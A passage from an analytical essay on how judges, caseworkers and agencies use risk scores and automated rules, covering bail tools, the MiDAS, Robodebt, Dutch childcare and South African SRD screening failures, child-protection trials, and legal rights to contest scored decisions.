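The judge orders bail when the risk exceeds c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). Suppose the judge gives a bad release twice the weight of a needless bail order. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 2), or 33 per cent. If the recommendation halves the weight the judge gives a bad release, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. The judge would then release a man with a 40 per cent risk instead of ordering bail, although neither he nor the forecast has changed.

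McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from the opposite side, with the penalty for being wrong against advice. Their judge bears the ordinary costs of an error plus an extra cost if the error went against the recommendation. Call this extra cost Δ_FP for jailing someone needlessly after a recommendation to release, and Δ_FN for a bad release after a recommendation to detain. The judge then has two thresholds:

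after "release": (c_FP + Δ_FP)/(c_FP + Δ_FP + c_FN)

after "detain": c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN + Δ_FN)

With the same costs as before and both penalties set to 1, the thresholds are 50 per cent and 25 per cent. Suppose the tool recommends detention because of a missed court date, and the judge learns at the hearing that the man was in hospital that day. After weighing everything, including the recommendation, the judge puts his risk at 30 per cent. The judge would release him if there were no penalty, but now detains him because 30 per cent is above the 25 per cent threshold. Unlike the radiologists who double-counted evidence, this judge has the right estimate but doesn't act on it, so the private information is wasted.

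In these examples, a judge who feels protected when following a recommendation to release and a judge who feels exposed when departing from it both have a threshold of 50 per cent, so we can't tell from decisions alone which kind of judge a Kentucky court has. But Δ_FP is probably small in practice, since nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved. Δ_FN may be large. Albright recounts that after someone given low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A recommendation to detain may therefore be harder to overrule than a recommendation to release.

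McLaughlin and Spiess propose that a tool should less often make the recommendation that people are afraid to overrule, and should give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that judges apply their ordinary threshold in doubtful cases. Their main model assumes that the judge and the tool's designer agree on how harmful each kind of error is, apart from the penalty. In Kentucky they probably disagreed. The law recommended lenient bail in 90 per cent of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32 per cent. To match what judges were doing, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. If the legislature was right about the harm of bail, moving the judges' threshold was an improvement.

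Albright measured judges' decisions but did not measure their fear of blame. A judge who took the new law as guidance about which mistake was worse would also have become more lenient, even without worrying about press coverage. The effect may also not last. Esthappan summarises a 2018 study of Kentucky by Megan Stevenson, which found that judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support declined.

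### What judges say about blame

Esthappan's interviews provide more direct evidence that blame matters. Judges said they dreaded releasing someone who then hurt somebody, and in one court they had a rule of thumb to avoid decisions that might put them in the next day's local paper. They knew of no comparable scrutiny for jailing a low-risk person. One judge admitted citing the score as a justification when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the judge did not. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges often opened by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they said they were doing so "despite" it and gave a brief reason.

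Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. But the example of the victim and the rise in lenient bail in Kentucky point the other way. It seems more likely that a score can protect a judge whether the decision is harsh or lenient, though judges need this protection less when they are harsh. The interviews also can't show how often this changes a decision, because Esthappan collected judges' own accounts and did not measure case outcomes.

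### The same score and different bail

The protection a recommendation gives may not apply equally to all defendants. In slides for a talk on the Kentucky study, Albright calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, 91.5 per cent of Black defendants and 94.8 per cent of white defendants would have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. After the reform, 36.7 per cent of Black defendants and 46 per cent of white defendants actually received it, a gap of 9.3 points. Black defendants were less likely to receive lenient bail than white defendants with identical scores, so the tool's inputs cannot explain the whole difference.

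Part of the gap came from differences between judges rather than within each judge's own decisions. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation, about a quarter of the average effect. Albright considered whether judges' experience, contested elections or local crime rates could explain this, and suggests that a recommendation may protect judges from criticism less in some counties than in others. This explanation is tentative, and the main text of the 2025 paper omits the racial comparison. But Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 version of the study that reported the same pattern, and in New York City, judges also rejected release recommendations in violent felony cases more often for Black defendants.

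### An umpire's preferred mistake

Officials may also worry that a machine will check their decisions afterwards. The clearest example comes from professional tennis, where Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) studied umpires whose calls an electronic review could overturn in public. According to Albright's summary, mistakes then had worse consequences for the umpires who made them. Tennis differs from legal settings in that umpires decide instantly, the correct call is known seconds later, and no one's freedom is at stake.

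If review makes every mistake more embarrassing by the same amount, an umpire has a reason to concentrate harder but no reason to favour one call over another. If it makes some mistakes more embarrassing than others, the umpire's calls should shift. Suppose that before review, wrongly calling a ball out and wrongly calling it in were equally bad, so the umpire called it out whenever that was more likely than not. If a wrong "out" call, which stops play, then becomes twice as embarrassing as a wrong "in" call, the umpire should call a ball out only when at least 67 per cent sure. The umpire will then make fewer wrong "out" calls and more wrong "in" calls.

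Auditing overrides could produce a similar shift. Since only bad releases become visible, a judge who expects an audit has a reason to jail more people. Some officials instead respond to monitoring by ignoring the tool. Esthappan cites earlier fieldwork in a southern courtroom where judges saw risk scores as oversight that devalued their skills, and effectively stopped using the scores.

### Workload

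A score also saves judges reading time. The court staff Esthappan interviewed most often said a pretrial hearing lasted five minutes. Judges often received the reports as the clerk called the case, and in three of the four courts a shortage of public defenders left some people without a lawyer to supply the missing facts. One judge said they normally looked for the reasons behind a high score, but when they were in a hurry, it was quicker to open the file and go straight to the number. Another found very high and very low scores useful and paid little attention to those in between.

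By these accounts, the same judge might question a score on a quiet day but accept it on a busy one. That would be a problem for any court that relies on judges to catch the tool's errors, because they would check least carefully when the other safeguards are also weakest. The study did not measure this, but a court could by comparing override rates on long and short dockets.

Workload can also make officials ignore a tool, if following it creates more work. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020 that adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. For people at low or high risk, the judge sees the words "Additional Information", which suggests ordering a background report before sentencing. The reports were meant to help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's criminal judges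 and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time".

Many judges had practical reasons for not requesting reports. A report can take 60 days, and the defendant may be in jail during that time. One judge refused to keep people there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so", as Pruss reports in a summary of the study. In Philadelphia and some other counties, the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. In others, the reports already included a different risk score. Probation officers, who write most of the reports, were relieved that they didn't get the large number of requests they had expected.

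The state's sentencing commission had also removed much of the information a judge might have used. It stopped displaying the risk score itself after receiving more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. The pandemic then disrupted the commission's information campaign, and some judges didn't know that the tool existed or where to find its output.

Most of the judges worried about racial bias or about overlooking the individual defendant, but Pruss found that these were secondary reasons for not using the tool. Even judges who were enthusiastic about risk assessment dismissed this tool. Pruss calls their behaviour algorithm aversion, but the narrower definition of that term requires evidence that the judges would have decided better by following the tool, and nobody has shown that. Only 17 per cent of the judges whom Pruss approached took part, and they were probably more familiar with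 risk tools than their colleagues. The commission's early analysis also found no effect on sentences. An outside audit before the launch had projected the tool's effects by assuming that judges would always follow it.

### Disagreement about what the decision is for

A judge can accept a forecast and still reject the recommendation. The judges in Esthappan's four courts had to protect the public and also impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring a defendant back to court. A score doesn't settle how to balance those duties. One judge described rejecting a recommendation of maximum conditions or electronic monitoring for a 62-year-old who was charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and whose long record had produced a high score. The same judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not take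 into account.

These overrides might be corrections or mistakes, depending on what one thinks bail is for. If its only purpose is to prevent missed court dates and new crimes, the judge needed evidence that the man with the gun was more dangerous than others with his score. If bail should also reflect the seriousness of the charge, more evidence about risk would not have changed the decision. Esthappan observes that many judges decided whether to follow a score based on their own moral views of particular charges, a habit that risk assessment is supposed to replace.

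Showing people a score might also change what they care about. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021) in which risk scores could make people give too much weight to risk and too little to other relevant considerations. Lee and colleagues add that this can undermine a policy's goals even when people's predictions improve. Virginia's judges were more resistant and kept most of their leniency towards young defendants, although the small relative rise in young people's incarceration suggests that the scores had some of the same effect.

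Kentucky's judges also kept many of their own priorities. They required money bail in about half of the cases where the law advised against it, although following the recommendation offered some protection from blame. They could override it with a few words. Even among people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors, about one in five did not get lenient bail. Doubts about the forecast can hardly explain those decisions, so the judges were probably acting out of habit or using bail for something other than managing risk.

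## What happens when tools screen benefit, fraud and child-protection cases?

When a welfare agency screens claims by computer, there may be nobody in the position of the Kentucky judge, who could reject a recommendation with a few words on the telephone. The computer compares every claim with other records, the agency sends a letter announcing a debt or a refusal, and the result stands unless the claimant proves it wrong. Few claimants have a lawyer, and some have to find payslips from years ago.

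Agencies work this way because they handle far more cases than a court does. Fraud is rare, so most flags can be false even if the tool is fairly accurate, as in the example of the invented welfare agency with 10,000 claims. Some of these systems apply a fixed rule to two sets of records instead of estimating risk. If the rule is wrong, it gives the wrong result for everyone in the same situation.

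### Michigan spreads wages over thirteen weeks

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify unemployment fraud and set penalties. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency averaged wages over the whole quarter.

Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks. Averaging her earnings over all 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000 in the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no earnings. The method works only for people who earn the same amount every week, and people who claim unemployment benefits have usually just stopped earning.

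The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a review that became public in December 2016. Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate applies to findings made by the computer system. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a separate figure for the cases with "some level of staff involvement", which were about 28,000 of the roughly 50,000 fraud findings. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent.

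Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the staff cases may have been stronger from the start, and human involvement may not have halved the errors. The staff also let through many bad findings. Averaged wages accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in their cases, presumably because they were looking at the same quarterly totals as the computer. Another 15 per cent came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5 per cent came from information that had arrived after the decision. The agency could have avoided the mistake in more than a fifth of the reversals by asking the claimant or waiting for more information.

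A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest, because the agency dropped an averaging case if the employer didn't supply a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. Both percentages cover only people the agency accused, so they don't measure how many frauds it missed.

The 50,000 findings involved about 40,000 people. Bridge Michigan describes all 40,000 as having made valid claims. That number must be too high, because the agency upheld more than half of the staff cases it had reviewed. If the same rate held for the remaining staff cases, about two thirds of all the findings were unsound.

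Some of the evidence came from people who appealed. The backlog of appeals rose to more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). A second audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). These explanations matter because a claimant who doesn't know that the agency averaged her wages has no reason to send a weekly breakdown.

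The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in autumn 2022, nine years after it began using the system to find fraud.

### Robodebt repeats the mistake

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015, relied on the same kind of averaging. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpayments from the 2010–11 financial year onward, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the later public inquiry. The method in effect treated many recipients as if they had earned a steady income all year. This works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who advised the inquiry.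 A student who worked full-time from July to December and received benefits from January to June would appear to have earned half her wage throughout the year.

The government could raise a debt without finding other evidence. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging on its own a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Recipients had to answer a letter to correct the figure, and some could not because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable people. But according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, it applied the markers of vulnerability inconsistently, and they often lapsed from people's files.

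*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The government refers to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, perhaps because it counted people whom the other estimate leaves out.

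The repeated error was easy to find, as one would expect with a formula, and technically simple to correct, but correcting it required an agency willing to do so. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. But each tribunal decision cancelled one person's debt and left the method in place for everyone else. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the following year the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

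### A risk score and an all-or-nothing rule in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a risk score from 2013 to choose which applications its staff should check. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority held that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. Staff reviewed the high-scoring applications, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they were not told why a score was high. They therefore had little way to tell whether a high score was justified.

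The repayment demands that followed were worse than the flag itself. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the year's childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The authority read the law as requiring full repayment, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. This rule made each false positive more harmful without changing how many there were. It also penalized paperwork mistakes almost as if they were fraud.

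Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised many more. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament took several years to piece together what had happened. A parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, the cabinet resigned a month later, and the government was still compensating parents in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the harm began with the score, because many parents came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies.

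### South Africa checks databases and bank accounts

In South Africa, the usual harm from screening is that people are refused a benefit. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have almost no income. They must apply online, and the social security agency then looks for their names in government databases, such as tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and asks banks how much money has entered their accounts. If deposits in a month exceed R624, the applicant gets nothing. If the database and bank checks conflict, the bank check prevails.

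The database check works only if the records are current, but both sides in the court case accepted that the government doesn't update them regularly. The bank check treats deposits as income, so someone who receives R700 from a sister to buy shoes for the sister's children fails it.

Twala (2025) found both checks unreasonable and unfair in the High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The judge accepted that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud and waste. But he concluded that officials kept using checks they knew to be inaccurate because the checks reduced the number of beneficiaries and so the cost. The National Treasury had argued that bank data was the most reliable available proof of a person's means, and that an appeal could correct any wrongful refusal.

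The appeal was a weak remedy because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence. The government conceded in court that this was too narrow. The organisations that brought the case say that 99 per cent of appeals fail, according to allAfrica. That figure does not show how many refusals were wrong. Nearly all of them could have been right, but a tribunal limited to the original information will also tend to repeat any original error. This is an extreme case of the correlated errors that make a second reader less useful.

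Nobody has a firm count of wrongful refusals. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate by a research unit that 35 per cent of eligible people were being rejected, about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred this from how often people move in and out of work and from the age of the unemployment records, which were one to two years old. They did not check a sample of refused applications. The rules have also changed since then.

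The checks also can't explain the whole fall in the number of recipients. Between March and April 2022, approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million and applications from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. New regulations that April lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, made applications online-only and gave the bank check priority. The approval rate was 69 per cent in both months, so almost the entire drop in approvals reflects people who did not apply under the new rules. Some may have stayed away because they expected the checks to exclude them, but the figures don't show how many. By March 2023, after a court settlement had raised the limit to R624, the approval rate had fallen to 59 per cent (8.3 million out of 14 million). Stricter or less accurate checks could have caused that decline, as could a change in who applied.

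A researcher at one of the organisations that sued gives another explanation in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026). She argues that the Treasury set the budget without estimating how many people would qualify, and that officials then had to find ways to keep the number of recipients within it.

The ruling may be overturned, as the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. According to Damons (2026), in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones or internet access. A later Treasury estimate put the cost at R74 billion, about twice the present level, with between 3 and 13 million more people qualifying, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended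 for Another Year, Minister Announces*. The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled when the social development department briefed Parliament later in the year, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

### Allegheny's hotline workers and the wrong scores

Child-protection agencies also screen large numbers of cases, but the tools discussed here leave the decision to people. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, most reports have come with a score from 1 to 20. Two models estimate each child's chances of entering foster care and of being reported again, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the report. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A false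 positive here is a needless investigation, and a false negative may leave a child in danger.

For some time a fault in the system produced wrong scores, mainly because database queries returned zeros where a family did have a history. This gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a rare chance to see what professionals do with a faulty tool. They recalculated the score that each worker should have seen and compared it with the one on the screen, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. (This is the hotline study that seemed to contradict the laboratory evidence of people missing a tool's worst outputs.)

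The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. The investigation rate for reports that deserved a mandatory flag rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers also corrected many of the tool's errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have had a mandatory flag whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the reports flagged as mandatory and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

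The recalculated score is only a forecast, so the workers' closer agreement with it doesn't prove that they were right. The results of the investigations give some evidence that they were. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the county never learned how its staff would cope with a tool that was badly wrong most of the time.

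De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could hear the allegation, which the score did not include, and had time to check the county's own records, where the family history was still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether new recruits would do as well.

Critics of the Allegheny tool worry most about race and poverty. After its launch, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers complied more readily with mandatory flags in poorer neighbourhoods. A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared four years of workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have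 produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9. In bail cases, by contrast, Kentucky's judges widened the racial gap implied by their tool's recommendations. A smaller gap isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows the true rate of abuse in each group.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny evidence compares periods and groups of cases, so other changes could have affected the results. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report on their randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020.

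Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to review new reports. One member read out the allegation, others looked up the family's history, and the team had to agree unanimously on whether to send an investigator. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could also open a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5 per cent, a 15 meant 14 per cent and a 20 meant 48 per cent. The model had an AUC of 0.76, somewhat better than the pretrial tools. Teams didn't have to use the score, but they recorded one in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it. Families stayed in the same group if somebody reported them again, so the teams could never see a score for families in the comparison group during the trial.

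Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after the report, rather than with the agency's own decisions, which the tool might have influenced. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer injury admissions. On an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That effect is larger than it sounds, because most reported children never come to serious harm, and even the children who entered foster care during the trial scored only 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

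The result is uncertain. The p-value for the index is 0.046, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to almost zero. The researchers named the six kinds of visit in advance but didn't specify how to combine them. Their most striking finding, a 60 per cent fall in the number of children in the worst 1 per cent for harm, amounts to about 9 fewer children per 1,000 and came from an analysis they hadn't planned. Hospital visits are also an imperfect sign of abuse. Still, unlike the Dane County trial, this trial found a benefit in the outcome that the agency exists to improve.

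Nearly everything in the score came from records that the workers could already open, so it could have done harm by leading them to count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists seem to have done. The Colorado teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring children, and the overall investigation rate stayed the same. Their meeting notes suggest that they talked more about family structure and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers from piecing together the history, which left more attention for the new allegation. They also suspect that workers asked whether a visit would help, the same question that the proposed triage score for bail addresses.

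The law did not allow the algorithm to decide cases alone, so the trial couldn't directly test whether people were needed. Grimon and Mills estimated from the data that the teams with the score did better than automatic decisions would have. The tool seemed to reduce disparities by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of the reductions was statistically significant, and fewer than 4 per cent of the children were Black.

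### Asking before acting

In Allegheny and Colorado, a flag led to a home visit, after which someone else decided whether the family needed services or a child had to leave home. In Michigan, Australia and South Africa, the output led directly to a penalty, a debt or a refusal, and any review came later. A home investigation still frightens parents and can intrude on a family that has done nothing wrong. But a mistaken investigation can end when the investigator finds nothing, whereas someone wrongly charged a debt under Australia's Robodebt scheme had to start the correction herself.

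Reviewing a case before the decision does little good unless the reviewer has evidence besides the tool's output. Michigan's staff took part before the decision and still approved thousands of findings based on averaged wages. Dutch officials looked at the files without knowing what had raised the score. The hotline workers, however, had the call itself and the original records.

The evidence for giving reviewers time is weaker, because no study here varied how much time reviewers had. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred that time matters partly from talking to county staff. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each report, but five people shared the work. Minutes may be enough when one of them has already looked up the records.

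This evidence does not show that better review would have fixed the failed schemes. Their rules were much cruder than the child-protection models, and agencies that wanted to recover money or stay within a budget had less reason to look for false positives. Counties that let researchers run trials are probably more careful than most. When a rule fails as badly as wage averaging did, the first remedy is to stop using it as proof.

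The number of cases also limits what human review can do. South Africa turned down about 5.7 million applications in March 2023. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 475,000 hours, or roughly 3,000 full-time staff for that month. An agency with that many cases could instead ask applicants to explain a database match, and send only the disputed answers to staff. Some people would never reply, as in Australia, so the agency would still have to decide whether they should lose the money for not replying.

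## Can a person contest a decision shaped by a score?

If the missed court date behind the man's score of 5 in the Dane County example belonged to somebody else, he would have scored 4 with the right record, and the recommendation on the printout would have been a signature bond. The bail order still stands unless he learns that the judge had a score, sees what went into it, shows that an entry is wrong, shows that the wrong entry changed the decision, and finds someone who can put it right while it still matters.

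He is better placed than most to contest his score, because the PSA's point values are public and his lawyer can read the printout. The people in the leading court cases had less information when they began their challenges.

### A smaller budget and no reason

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor visits, fills in a form and enters the answers into software that calculates a budget. One woman's calculation for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. After other adjustments, the total set a limit on the care she could buy.

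In July 2011 the state changed the formula, and many budgets fell. The letters gave the new amount but no reason for the drop, according to a case summary by Midpage. The state called the reasons trade secrets, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the recipients. The recipients sued in January 2012. A federal judge restored the old budgets while the case continued, and in 2015 an appeals court agreed that a notice must contain enough detail for someone to prepare a defence.

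Even then the state struggled to write an adequate letter. Its third version let the assessor tick a box saying that she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected this version because an assessor could tick the box after relying on a relative's remark or a document without mentioning either, so the recipient would not know what to dispute.

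### Seeing the workings

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. Loomis knew his score, but Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, would not disclose how the tool weighted its inputs. He argued that he therefore could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

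The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's record, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times), and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He also had the same assessment as the judge.

That helps with a wrong record but not with much else. A man who can prove that 12 arrests should read 2 still can't work out what his score should have been. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS took account of sex. Loomis thought that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. The court approved the use of sex because it makes forecasts more accurate, but did not establish which account was true. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS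 worked and got few answers. The court had also turned down a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the tool.

In Idaho the secret document was a booklet of about 20 pages in which assessors scored people's abilities and behaviour. Recipients could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Its publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and let people be coached on their answers. Assessors copied point scores by hand from page to page, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but nobody could prove a copying mistake without the booklet. Judge B. Lynn Winmill applied the usual American test for due process, which weighs the person's stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of a further safeguard, and the burden on the government. He ruled that the ban violated due process, and that a court order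 restricting further disclosure would meet most of the publisher's concerns.

European law reaches a similar compromise through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She won an order for an explanation, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little and claimed that the details were trade secrets, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*.

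In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, but need not disclose the algorithm, according to a summary by Data Protection Hub. If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or authority can examine the disputed material in private. The ruling should help someone who wants to know why a good score led to a refusal. It is less useful to someone who suspects that the formula itself is bad, because testing the formula requires other people's data.

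### Errors that one person can prove

An error in the record is the easiest kind to prove. The man in Dane County needs a document showing that the missed court date was not his, and then anyone can add up the points again.

Proving that a rule is bad takes more work, but one proof can help everyone the rule affects. The Idaho recipients' lawyers obtained the history of the budget tool. The state had begun with 3,512 records, thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and ended with 733 that its software could use. One record had shown a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of people, but they had never checked the actual number. Before the state abolished a form of human review, reviewers had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. The people who sought a review presumably had the most to complain about, so that figure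 isn't the tool's error rate. Winmill concluded that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process.

It is nearly impossible for one person to disprove a poor prediction. In the invented table of 1,000 defendants, 100 people in the high-risk band returned to court, which was half the band. Each of them could truthfully have promised to return, but some of those who didn't return could have made the same promise sincerely. The forecast of 50 per cent was also accurate for the band as a whole.

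Showing that a tool forecasts badly requires data on many people, and Loomis had none for his own state because Wisconsin had not finished a study of how well COMPAS worked there. The court treated the missing study as a reason for caution but still allowed the score to be used, so the state's lack of data put the defendant at a disadvantage.

### When the score was only one factor

Even if the man in Dane County proves that his record was wrong, the judge can reply that the score was one factor among several and that the police affidavit justified bail anyway.

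Loomis's challenge failed for much the same reason. At sentencing, the judge had ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". When Loomis asked for a new sentence, the judge said it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. It held that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the determining factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it.

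Only the judge can say what he would have done without the score, and he is being asked to defend his own sentence. He may have been sincere, but he also said that the high scores "reinforced" his view, and COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, which he had already weighed. A judge who counted the same evidence twice could say the same thing. Requiring judges to list independent reasons doesn't solve this, because a judge can have several good reasons that would not have been enough without the score.

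Dane County's trial shows how hard it is to prove that a score changed a decision. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the printout raised the judge's use of it from 43 to 52 per cent. If the printout never led the judge to decide against cash bail in such cases, it changed the result for 9 of every 52 people given cash bail, or about one in six. No defendant could use these figures to show that the printout probably changed his own result. Wisconsin requires still stronger proof, since a defendant who claims that the court relied on an improper factor must prove it by "clear and convincing" evidence.

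### SCHUFA and the pattern of decisions

The CJEU got around this difficulty in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to delete data. According to the law firm TLT, SCHUFA answered that it had made no automated decision, because the bank was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application.

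The argument mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law allows. The prohibition applies whether or not the person objects, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. If a bank employee's approval had been enough to avoid Article 22, SCHUFA could have declined to explain its score, and the bank would have struggled to explain a calculation it had never seen.

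The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it relied on the German court's account that banks almost always refused applicants with an insufficient score. OQ therefore did not have to prove what a particular employee would have done without the score. The case then went back to Germany, where a court had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring, according to Michalsons.

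Under this test, the hypothetical reviewer who confirms 95 per cent of flags would probably count as part of an automated decision, regardless of what he signs. A judge who departs from a recommendation in a quarter of cases probably would not. But the test sets no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement can overstate a tool's influence, since Dane County's judge usually matched the tool even without seeing the printout.

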